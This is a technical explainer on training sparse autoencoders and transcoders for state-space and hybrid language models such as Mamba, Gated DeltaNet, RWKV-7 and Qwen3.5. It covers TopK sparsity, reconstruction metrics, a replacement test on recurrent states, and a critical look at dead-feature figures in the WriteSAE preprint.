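# Sparse autoencoders on state-space and hybrid models: TopK sparsity, dictionary width and dead features

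## Sparse autoencoders, state-space models and hybrids

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, in a form people can inspect. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. An SAE expresses each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may contain tens of thousands of them. When training goes well, many of the directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a language or a punctuation mark.

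Researchers developed the method on Transformers, the architecture of most language models. A Transformer's central part is attention, a layer in which each token collects information directly from all earlier tokens. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, so several groups have built models that replace some or all of the attention. Mamba and RWKV-7 instead carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. The Evo models, which work on DNA sequences, rely mostly on very long convolutions. Qwen3.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, mixes recurrent layers with ordinary attention. SAEs on such models are newer and there is less evidence about them, so much of the advice on training them still comes from work on Transformers.

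### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. In language models, looking at which inputs make a neuron's value large usually doesn't show what the neuron represents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

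The leading explanation is superposition. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. A network that represents each concept as a direction can therefore store far more than *d* concepts if only a few are active at a time. The concepts then interfere with each other, so one active concept looks like a faint trace of several others.

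In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear what generalizes to real networks.

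The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer in a Transformer. Rotating this whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the model's outputs unchanged. The coordinates have no special status, so there is little reason to expect any of them to line up with a concept.

### The autoencoder, written out

If concepts are directions, and few are active at once, then one can try to find the directions by looking for a dictionary that rebuilds every activation from a handful of entries. An SAE does this with one hidden layer. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers, and let the hidden layer have $n$ units, with $n$ larger than $d$. Then

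$$z_{pre} = W_{enc}(x - b)$$
$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(z_{pre})$$
$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b$$

The bias $b$ is a vector of $d$ numbers that the SAE subtracts from the input $x$ before encoding and adds back after decoding. The encoder $W_{enc}$ is an $n \times d$ matrix, and multiplying by it gives one number per hidden unit, the pre-activation. The sparsity rule then sets most of these to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder $W_{dec}$ is a $d \times n$ matrix whose column $i$ is the direction for unit $i$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is $b$ plus the directions of the remaining units, each multiplied by its unit's value. Training adjusts $W_{enc}$, $W_{dec}$ and $b$ to minimize the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, while the language model stays frozen.

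A hidden unit together with its decoder direction is a *feature* of the SAE, and the set of all decoder directions is the dictionary. The ratio $n/d$ is the expansion factor. The superposition literature also uses "feature" for the concepts inside the model, which can be confusing because researchers want to know whether the SAE's features match those concepts.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a set of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released for its own models. For Qwen3.5-2B, the activation vector has 2,048 numbers and the dictionary has about 32,000 features, of which either 50 or 100 may be active on any token. With the limit of 50, a reader gets a list of 50 feature numbers and their strengths instead of 2,048 opaque coordinates.

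Published versions of the TopK autoencoder differ slightly. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) add a second bias, one number per feature, after the encoder and apply a ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero) before selecting the $k$ largest values. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) leave out the second bias. Their code includes the ReLU, but they found the training curves indistinguishable without it, since the $k$ largest values are almost always positive at sensible settings. In every version, a feature that is never selected receives no training signal from the squared error and can stay inactive permanently.

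Researchers first applied SAEs to language models in 2023, using a slightly different design. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two small Transformers, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their SAEs used a plain ReLU and added an L1 penalty to the loss. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the feature strengths, so it pushes most of them to zero but also weakens the ones that should stay on. One feature fired almost only on apostrophes. Deleting it from the model's activations mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as one would hope for a feature that detects possessives and contractions.

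### Measuring quality

The measures in common use ask how sparse the code is and how much it loses.

**L0** is the average number of active features per token. In a TopK SAE it is $k$ at most.

**Variance explained** is, in the wording of *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction preserves. With $\mu$ for the average activation and E for an average over tokens, it is

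$$1 - \frac{E\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{E\,\|x - \mu\|^2}$$

An SAE that always returned the average vector would score 0. Gao and colleagues report only the fraction on the right, which they call normalized error, so lower is better in their results.

**Loss recovered** tests the reconstruction inside the running model. One replaces the activation with $\hat{x}$ at some layer, lets the remaining layers run, and records how well the model still predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the score as

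$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

where $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the losses are 3.0, 3.4 and 13.0. The score is then $9.6/10$, or 96%.

On any architecture, a loss recovered in the high nineties on the residual stream is weak evidence of a good reconstruction, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million features on GPT-4, had a loss recovered of 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

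These numbers don't measure whether the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active feature, by giving each possible activation its own entry, but its features would be uninformative. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs on two Transformers, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and concluded that the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity is a "necessary but not sufficient" test. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, were slightly worse on these measures but clearly better at separating concepts.

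*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same pattern on synthetic data, where the true features are known. SAEs that use matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to fit the remaining error, explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them better while explaining less variance. Variance explained is therefore worth reporting mainly to rule out SAEs that reconstruct their inputs badly.

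### From a fixed recurrence to Mamba

A state-space layer carries a memory forward and updates it once per token:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the recurrent state, and $y_t$ is the output. The matrix $A$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B$ how the new token enters, and $C$ what the layer reads out. Substituting the formula into itself gives

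$$y_t = CB\,x_t + CAB\,x_{t-1} + CA^2B\,x_{t-2} + \dots$$

which is a convolution: a weighted sum over past inputs, with weights that depend only on how long ago each one came. The two forms give identical results. Training can use the convolution, which handles all positions in parallel, and text generation can use the recurrence, whose cost per token stays constant.

The weakness is that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same for every token, so the layer cannot keep an important word and skip a filler word. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, removed this restriction by computing $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ from the current input:

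$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t, \qquad A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$$

The underlying $A$ stays fixed, with negative entries in the default real-valued setup. A large $\Delta_t$ makes $A_t$ close to zero, so the layer discards its previous state and keeps only the current token. A small $\Delta_t$ makes $A_t$ close to one, so the state stays nearly unchanged. In the simplest case, with one state value per channel, the update is $h_t = (1 - g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, where the gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. Because the weights depend on the input, the layer can't be computed as a convolution, so Gu and Dao compute the recurrence directly with a parallel algorithm designed for GPUs.

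### Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7

Later layers of this kind use a matrix as their state and store key-value pairs in it. For each token, the layer computes a key vector $k_t$, a value vector $v_t$ and a query vector $q_t$, as attention does. It writes the pair into the state as the product $k_t v_t^\top$. To read from the state, it computes $S_t^\top q_t$, a mixture of the stored values weighted by how well each key matches the query.

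Mamba-2 does this with one extra ingredient, a decay $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the input:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

Apart from details of parameterization, this is attention without the softmax (which normalizes the matching scores) and with the influence of older tokens decaying. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) built Mamba-2 on this correspondence between transformers and state-space models, and they report that its core layer runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's.

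Decay is a blunt tool, as it fades all stored pairs at the same rate. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined it with the delta rule, an old error-correction rule that overwrites the value stored under one particular key. The resulting layer is Gated DeltaNet:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t\,k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top$$

The writing strength $\beta_t$ also lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that $k_t$ has length 1 and that the state returned $v_{old}$ for this key before the update. Afterwards it returns $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)\,v_{old} + \beta_t v_t$. With $\alpha_t = 1$ and $\beta_t = 0.9$, this is $0.1\,v_{old} + 0.9\,v_t$, so the new value mostly replaces the old one, while anything stored under a perpendicular key is unchanged. The Mamba-2 rule would return $\alpha_t v_{old} + v_t$, which adds the new value to what remains of the old one.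 Setting $\alpha_t$ near zero in Gated DeltaNet still clears the old state all at once, which helps when the subject changes.

RWKV-7, from Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, is a more flexible relative. In the same layout its update reads

$$S_t = \left(\mathrm{diag}(w_t) - (a_t \odot \kappa_t)\,\kappa_t^\top\right) S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

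where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The decay $w_t$ and the removal strength $a_t$ are now vectors, so each key channel can have its own rate. The key $\kappa_t$ that governs removal also differs from the key $k_t$ that governs writing. The state is a 64 × 64 matrix in each of the layer's heads (parallel copies of the mechanism). Anyone who goes to the original papers should know that Yang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues print the transposes of the equations given here, with keys along the columns of the state.

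All of these states have a fixed size, which limits what the models can recall. Yang and colleagues tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on retrieving a pass-key from a text of about 8,000 tokens. Mamba-2 scored 30.4% and Gated DeltaNet 91.8%. When the target was a long random identifier in a text of 4,000 tokens, Mamba-2 scored 4.6% and Gated DeltaNet 27.6%.

### Hyena, the long convolution in DNA models

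*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) introduced the Hyena layer, which keeps the convolution form of the state-space layer but drops the recurrence. In a fixed state-space layer, the weight on an input $j$ tokens back must equal $CA^jB$. Hyena instead generates its weights with a small neural network, and they can extend over the whole sequence. It surrounds the convolution with multiplicative gates, as in the earlier state-space model H3. The generated weights do not in general correspond to a short recurrence, so the layer may not have a compact state to inspect.

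Hyena's convolution weights also depend only on distance, as in the older state-space layers. Gu and Dao measured the effect with a task that requires copying marked tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. They kept H3's arrangement of gates and swapped the layer inside it. Accuracy was 30.1% with Hyena, 57.0% with the fixed state-space layer, and 99.7% with Mamba's input-dependent layer. Designers of DNA models still use long convolutions because DNA sequences are very long. HyenaDNA uses them throughout, and the Evo models combine them with a smaller number of attention layers.

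### How a hybrid is laid out

A hybrid model combines many recurrent layers with a few attention layers. Attention can retrieve the keys and values of any past token exactly because it stores them all, but this store grows with each token. Using only a few attention layers restores exact recall while keeping most of the speed of a recurrent model.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and its successor Qwen3.5 repeat a pattern of four layers: three recurrent layers that use Gated DeltaNet and one attention layer. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, so 18 are recurrent and six use attention. Every layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

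### The residual stream and the recurrent state

In all these models, each layer reads one vector per token from the residual stream and adds a vector of the same size back, whatever the layer does internally. In Mamba, the new residual vector is the old one plus a projection of the state-space layer's gated output, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Universality*. A standard SAE needs only a collection of such vectors, so it works on Mamba or a hybrid without modification. Wang and colleagues used the same recipe for the Transformer Pythia-160M and for Mamba-130M, both with 768-dimensional vectors and dictionaries of 24,576 features, and repeated the comparison on RWKV. *Qwen-Scope* applied one pipeline to every layer of the attention-only Qwen3 models and the hybrid Qwen3.5 models.

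In interpretability work, researchers can study the outputs of a Transformer layer's attention and feed-forward parts separately. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, a blog post about a related technique, explains that Mamba combines the mixing of information across tokens and the processing within each token in a single unit, so it has no cleanly separated feed-forward output to analyze.

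The recurrent state is the larger difference, because an attention layer has no equivalent. Attention computes a past token's keys and values directly from that token's residual vector, so an SAE on the residual stream at least covers the information that later tokens can retrieve. A recurrent layer stores information from many tokens in one matrix, where some of it fades or is partly overwritten, and no single residual vector shows what remains. A name written to the state at token 10 and read from it at token 500 may be invisible in the residual stream in between. The matrix is also large, with 16,384 numbers in a single head of a Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-0.8B. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trains SAEs directly on this state, which requires changes to the decoder.

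### Collecting the training data

Harvesting activations means running the frozen model over a large body of text and saving the vector at the chosen layer for each token as a training example. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million activations for one set of dictionaries, while Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens.

Gao and colleagues chose a late layer (five-sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models, three-quarters through GPT-2 small), expecting it to hold many features without yet being specialized for predicting the next token. They subtracted the average of each vector's own coordinates from every coordinate, then scaled the vector to length 1. This differs from mean-centering, which subtracts the average vector over many tokens. The Qwen team discarded activations of extreme length, which were most common at the first token of a sequence in Qwen3-1.7B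 and Qwen3-8B, both ordinary Transformers.

Neighbouring tokens in a document produce similar activation vectors, so a training batch drawn from a single passage would bias the SAE towards that passage's subject. The usual remedy is to fill a buffer with activations from many documents, draw batches from it at random, and refill it as it empties. Only the stored activations are shuffled, because the model has to read each passage in order.

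Passage length probably deserves more thought on a recurrent model than on a Transformer. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, and Young used 1,024. In a 64-token passage, a recurrent layer that starts from an empty state never has to hold more than 64 tokens, so an SAE would get no examples of the crowded states that long documents produce. Anyone collecting the state itself from Qwen3.5 also has to copy it before the next token is processed, because the model's Gated DeltaNet code overwrites it in place.

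## Which activations are decomposed: layer outputs or recurrent state

Three parts of a recurrent layer can be decomposed: its input and output vectors, the computation that maps inputs to outputs, and the state it keeps between tokens. According to Young, earlier SAEs on Mamba and RWKV models all decomposed the vectors. Decomposing the computation or the state requires a different kind of dictionary, and the word "feature" means something different for each.

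When an SAE decomposes vectors, each feature is a direction. A feature found in the residual stream may come from any layer up to that point, while one found in a single layer's output must come from that layer. In either place, an active feature shows that its direction is present at the current token, but not how the layer computed it or what the layer has stored for later tokens.

### Transcoders: decomposing the computation

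A transcoder is built like an SAE, with one wide hidden layer and few active units, but it learns a different task. It receives the input $x$ of some part of the model, usually a Transformer's feed-forward network, and has to predict that part's output $y$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

A transcoder feature adds its decoder direction to the output to the extent that the input contains its encoder direction.

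Transcoders make it easier to trace how features in one layer affect features in another. Suppose feature $j$ in an early layer is active with strength 2, and the dot product between its decoder direction and the encoder direction of a later feature $i$ is 0.3. Then $j$ adds 0.6 to the pre-activation of $i$. *DifFRACT* (2026) explains that the 0.3 is the same for every input if the path runs only through feed-forward networks. On paths through attention, researchers freeze the attention weights that the model computed for one prompt, so the resulting circuit holds only for that prompt. With SAEs, the features before and after a feed-forward network are connected through its nonlinearity, so no single dot product gives the effect of one on the other. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders because SAEs "do not cleanly expose causal relations between features".

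A transcoder's prediction may differ from the real output of the layer it imitates. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* keeps this difference in the circuit as a separate error node. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that a transcoder may also predict the output well by a shortcut that the model doesn't use, so the explanation may fail on unfamiliar data. To check a feature in Qwen3 models, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) changed the feature's strength and added the resulting difference, $W_{dec}(z' - z)$, to the real output of the feed-forward network. This preserves the rest of the real output, including whatever the transcoder failed to capture.

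Transcoders usually cover one layer each. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also describes cross-layer transcoders, which read one feed-forward network's input and help predict the outputs of all later ones. All of this work is on Transformers.

### A transcoder for Mamba

Mamba has no separate feed-forward network to imitate. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* therefore trains a transcoder, the MambaCoder, on the whole Mamba block. Links between two MambaCoder features are the same dot products as before. To find out which earlier token a feature depends on, the post unrolls the recurrence. In the notation used earlier for Mamba, input $s$ contributes to output $t$ with the weight

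$$\alpha_{t,s} = C_t \left(\prod_{j=s+1}^{t} A_j\right) B_s$$

which plays the role of an attention weight. (The post prints the product from $j = s$, but the recurrence gives $s+1$.) Mamba runs a separate state-space model for each channel, so there is one such weight per channel, and the post treats every channel as an attention head.

The block also has a short convolution before the state-space model and a multiplicative gate after it, which don't fit this formula. For each, the post measures the ratio of the activations after the operation to those before it and multiplies by that ratio, which it calls a "brute approximation". For a given input, this is exact for the gate, because the gate multiplies each channel by a number. The convolution mixes neighbouring tokens, so using the ratio attributes the neighbours' contributions to a single token.

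The demonstration uses a four-layer Mamba model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicted words such as "excited". After "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", it predicted "hungry", and one feature in layer 1 became strongly active. Artificially activating that feature after "I'm so" also produced "hungry", which shows that the feature causes the prediction. Tracing backwards showed that the feature depended mainly on one channel of the layer 0 block, which carried information from the token "eat". This evidence covers only one feature in a tiny model.

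The MambaCoder has a deeper limitation on a block with memory. Its only input is the current token's vector, but the block's output also depends on its state. When the current vector contains no information about what the layer retrieves from the state, no function of that vector can reproduce the output. The "hungry" feature avoided this problem because layer 0 had already moved the information about "eat" to the last token before layer 1 read it. The post argues that a related gap is minor because most information has moved between tokens before the last layer. That is less reassuring for hybrid models, whose recurrent layers are there partly to retrieve information over long distances.

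### The recurrent state as a matrix

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studied how Mamba picks the right name to finish a sentence that mentions two people. Without training a dictionary, it found evidence that the state-space part of layer 39 stores the names linearly, which suggests that a linear method can find information in a recurrent state.

Young's *WriteSAE*, a single-author preprint of May 2026, trains a dictionary on the recurrent state. Most of the experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, in which every recurrent layer has 16 heads and each head's state is a 128 × 128 matrix. The simplest approach, which Young calls a flat SAE, is to treat the matrix as a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary SAE on it. Each feature's decoder direction then has 16,384 parameters.

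At each token, Gated DeltaNet adds one product of a key and a value, $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$, to its recurrent state. This matrix has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. A flat decoder direction, reshaped into a 128 × 128 matrix, can have any rank up to 128, so it may mix many of these updates. WriteSAE restricts each decoder entry, or atom, to the form $v_i w_i^\top$, where each vector has 128 numbers. Each atom therefore has 256 parameters, 64 times fewer than a flat direction.

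How much rank-1 atoms shrink the whole SAE depends on the encoder. A flat SAE with 2,048 features has about 67 million parameters. Rank-1 atoms reduce this to 34 million if the encoder stays dense, with 16,384 weights per feature. Young also tried a bilinear encoder, which computes each pre-activation as $p_i^\top S_t\, r_i$ from two learned vectors $p_i$ and $r_i$ and brings the total down to about 1.1 million. This resembles the layer's own read operation, with $p_i$ as a fixed query and $r_i$ dotted with the value it retrieves.

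Training uses the TopK objective on the mean-centered state. Let $M$ be the average state and $x = \mathrm{vec}(S_t - M)$ the centered state written as a list. The SAE minimizes

$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}(a)} a_i\,\mathrm{vec}(v_i w_i^\top) \Big\|^2 + \lambda_{aux} L_{dead}$$

where $a_i$ are the pre-activations, $k$ is 32, and $L_{dead}$ is an auxiliary term to revive dead features. The dictionary has 2,048 atoms for a state of 16,384 numbers, so its expansion factor is 1/8. The vector SAEs described earlier had factors of 16 and 32.

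The data came from 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 5 million states per head. At two bytes per number, the states for a single head take up roughly 170 GB. This may explain why nobody trains SAEs on states at the scale that Gao and colleagues reached with GPT-4's activations.

The rank-1 restriction raises reconstruction error only slightly where one direction dominates the state. At layers 1 and 9, the error was 8% and 4% higher than the flat SAE's. At layer 17, where the state is more spread out, it was 75% higher.

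### The replacement test

As with SAEs on vectors, low reconstruction error would not show that the atoms correspond to anything the layer does. Work on compressing these states runs into the same difficulty: *SPARE* (2026) notes that a compressed state must support successive reads and writes, which is more than approximating a single matrix. Young therefore tests whether an atom can stand in for one of the model's own writes:

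1. Run the model on text up to token $t$, encode the state of one head, and pick the active atom with the largest value.
2. Remove the model's write $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ from the state and insert the atom, rescaled so that its entries have the same overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares).
3. Let the model continue, and compare its next-token probabilities $p$ with the original probabilities $q$ using the KL divergence, $\sum p \log(p/q)$, which is zero if they are identical.
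4. Repeat from the same starting state with the write deleted and nothing inserted, and again with a random rank-1 matrix of the same size.

The atom passes at a position if its KL divergence is lower than that of deletion. An atom unrelated to the write should have a pass rate of about half or lower.

On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the atom passed at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, taken from head 4 of layers 1, 9 and 17. At 89.5% of the positions, the atom did best, deletion second-best and the random matrix worst. The layer 9 positions came from a pool of eight atoms chosen mainly for their resemblance to the model's writes, but a wider test with 87 atoms at the same head gave 89.8%, and the 15 usable heads of layer 9 averaged 89.3%, so the choice of atoms and head doesn't explain the result.

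On Mamba-2-370M, the atom passed at 88.1% of 2,500 positions drawn from 100 atoms. For this model, Young changed the atom's shape to match Mamba-2's update, which the preprint describes as "diagonal". In Yang and colleagues' formula for Mamba-2, given earlier, the write is instead a rank-1 key-value product, as in Gated DeltaNet. The discrepancy matters because Young's explanation of why the models differ orders them by the rank of their writes.

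Passing means only that the atom works better than deletion. In layer 1, the median KL divergence was 2.07 with the atom, 2.82 with deletion and 3.58 with the random matrix, so the atom repaired about a quarter of the damage. The atom did much better in layer 9, where the corresponding values were 0.40, 1.09 and 2.02. The size of these effects is also unclear, because the preprint reports typical per-atom values of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for the same kind of test and doesn't explain the roughly thousandfold difference.

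The rescaling in step 2 causes another problem. One atom that did not resemble the model's writes passed at about 93% of positions when inserted at its own, small strength. When Young scaled it up to the size of the model's write, its KL divergence rose to more than ten times that of deletion. Young says the wider test couldn't detect this because the atom's natural strength is small, which implies that the wider test did not rescale the atoms. Inserting an atom at a small strength is close to deleting the write, so passing means less.

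### The flat baseline and the failures

If the shape of the atom matters, a flat SAE should do worse than one with rank-1 atoms. Young trained a flat SAE on the same states, folded its reconstruction back into a matrix, and used a singular value decomposition to extract the best rank-1 approximation. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, this approximation passed the test at 91.36% of 1,851 positions, and the rank-1 atoms passed at 91.25%. The main benefit that WriteSAE claims is therefore absent on the model where it works best. Young attributes this to decay, which leaves the Gated DeltaNet state close to rank 1 anyway, so both methods find the same direction. On Mamba-2, the rank-1 atoms did better, 82.9% to 76.3%, in an earlier version of the test.

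The test also came out at chance on three of the five models:

| Model | Atom better than deletion | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 92.4% | 4,851 |
| Mamba-2-370M | 88.1% | 2,500 |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 48.3% | 395 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 48% | 600 |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 45.3% | 6,591 |

The Qwen3.5-4B result is the most worrying because the architecture and recipe are the same as for the smaller model. Its SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the smaller model's, so Young rules out undertraining. The objective is a likelier cause. The SAE learns to reconstruct the accumulated state, but the test measures whether an atom can replace the latest write, which the loss does not reward. Young proposes adding a term that does. Young also writes in an appendix that the test succeeds throughout the Qwen3.5 range, and in the conclusion that atoms beat deletion on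 RWKV-7, but the numbers in the table contradict both claims.

DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet without the decay, shows the same gap from the other side. Young measured how closely each atom resembles the model's writes by the cosine between them, and called the write-aligned atoms registers and the others bundles. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the registers have a typical cosine of 0.26, which is low in absolute terms but far above the 0.01 or so that unrelated directions have in a space of 16,384 dimensions. A sweep over $k$ on layer 12 of DeltaNet gave:

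| $k$ | Registers | Bundles | Dead | Median cosine of registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 118 | 1,930 | none |
| 64 | 2 | 442 | 1,604 | 0.218 |
| 128 | 6 | 425 | 1,617 | 0.997 |

At $k = 32$ no atoms aligned with the writes, and at $k = 128$ six matched them almost perfectly. A larger $k$ does not seem to be enough for DeltaNet, though, because its chance-level result comes from this same layer and head, which has the clearest atoms. Without decay, the state adds up everything the layer has written, and its main direction, which holds 98% of the variance, is an average over the whole text. Young's explanation is that the atom matches this average, which carries little information about the particular write the atom replaces.

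Alignment also fails to predict success where the replacement test works. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, registers passed at 91.4% of positions and bundles at 89.0%, a difference well within the noise. On Mamba-2, the correlation between an atom's cosine and its pass rate was 0.008. The cosine therefore describes the dictionary's geometry but is a poor substitute for running the test.

### Predicting and editing the output

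A rank-1 atom makes it possible to write down what a change to the state should do to the output. Suppose one adds the atom $v_i w_i^\top$ to the state at some token. With keys along the rows of the state, the score of a candidate next token at a later position $t$ should change by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx G\,\langle v_i, q_t\rangle\,\langle w_i, u\rangle$$

where $q_t$ is the query with which the layer reads, $u$ holds the output weights for the candidate token, and $G$ is the product of the decays $\alpha$ in between. The change is large if the query matches the atom's key side, its value side points towards the token, and the model hasn't forgotten it in the meantime. Young prints this with $v_i$ and $w_i$ exchanged, which fits a transposed state.

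The preprint reports that the formula explains 98% of the variance in the measured changes, "with no fitted parameters". But an appendix describes estimating $G$ by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, feature and token, which leaves the formula much less to predict. In a separate experiment, Young used the formula to choose what to write into the state, then compared predicted and measured changes over 2,000 trials. The predicted direction was right in 84.6% of them, but the correlation between predicted and measured size was only 0.16. On Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, the formula did worse than always predicting the average change. Young concludes that the formula depends on the kind of gate that Gated DeltaNet uses, which would explain the poor result on Mamba-2 but not on Qwen3.5-4B.

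The editing experiments had mixed results. When the model initially ranked a target word between 100th and 1,000th, writing a chosen direction into the state at three consecutive tokens made the word appear in the next 20 tokens in all 300 trials, up from a third of trials. Words ranked far lower never appeared. The direction came from the model's output weights, so the experiment shows that editing the state can steer the model, but it isn't evidence about the dictionary.

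Deleting a learned atom where it was active is a more direct check. This lowered the log-probability of the token the atom most promotes by a median of 0.116, but that token already ranked around 68,000th, so the change would never be visible in generated text.

The best behavioural evidence for the learned features comes from Qwen3.5-4B. Amplifying features associated with sentence boundaries cut line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, averaged over 40 prompts, while amplifying random features did not reduce them. Amplifying features for proper nouns in another layer had no effect.

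### How many features are dead

Young states that 32% of features were dead with the bilinear encoder and 80% with the flat SAE, over a sweep of 720 runs with 2,048 features and $k = 32$. Yet at layer 9, head 4, where most of the analysis takes place, only 316 of 2,048 atoms were alive (222 registers and 94 bundles). That is 85% dead. The appendices give more numbers for Qwen3.5-0.8B:

| Setting | Dictionary | Dead |
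|---|---|---|
| 720-run sweep | bilinear encoder | 32% |
| 720-run sweep | flat | 80% |
| Main head, $k = 32$ | rank-1 atoms | 85% |
| Main head, separate sweep, $k = 16$ | rank-1 atoms | 92% |
| Main head, separate sweep, $k = 32$ | rank-1 atoms | 92% |
| Main head, separate sweep, $k = 64$ | rank-1 atoms | 86% |
| 500,000 states per head, 20 epochs | rank-1 atoms, dense encoder | 83.6% |
| 500,000 states per head, 20 epochs | flat | 86.6% |
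| 500,000 states per head, 20 epochs | bilinear encoder | 93.3% |
| 5 million states per head, 200 epochs | bilinear encoder | 85.8% |
| 5 million states per head, 200 epochs | flat | 93.4% |
| 5 million states per head, 200 epochs | rank-1 atoms, dense encoder | 94.0% |

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the encoder. The 32% is for the bilinear encoder, while the 316 live atoms may come from a dictionary with a dense encoder. Young says that dense-encoder dictionaries keep between 300 and 1,200 atoms alive, which fits 316, and the 85% is close to the 83.6% for the dense encoder after 20 epochs. But another passage says that the main head's split into registers and bundles came from a bilinear encoder, in which case the encoder would not explain the discrepancy.

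Even on the charitable reading, the itemized results don't match the 32% figure. The two bilinear-encoder runs they cover had 93.3% and 85.8% dead features. The bilinear encoder was the worst of the three after the short training and the best after the long one, so its advantage depends on how long it trains. The appendix that Young cites for the 32% compares reconstruction errors and has no dead-feature counts. For an SAE on a Gated DeltaNet state, 84% to 94% dead is a better estimate. The larger Qwen3.5 models fall in the same range, with 88% at 4B and 89% at 27B.

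The two entries for the main head at $k = 32$ also differ, with 316 live atoms in one and 173 in the other. The 316 come from BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active features per batch and lets it vary between tokens. Young doesn't say whether the sweep over $k$, which produced the 173, also used BatchTopK, so a difference in rule may or may not explain the gap. In that sweep, raising $k$ from 16 to 64 increased the live atoms from 167 to 292, still a small part of the dictionary.

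JumpReLU, which keeps every feature whose activation exceeds a learned threshold, left only 16 features dead at the main head. However, about 1,142 features were active per token, more than half the dictionary, which makes the code hard to interpret.

The SAEs behind these figures already used an auxiliary loss and periodic resampling to limit dead features. Resampling resets features that have been silent for 100 training steps. Young reports that dropping either method roughly doubles the share of dead features. That share can't double from 85%, so the result must come from runs with far fewer dead features.

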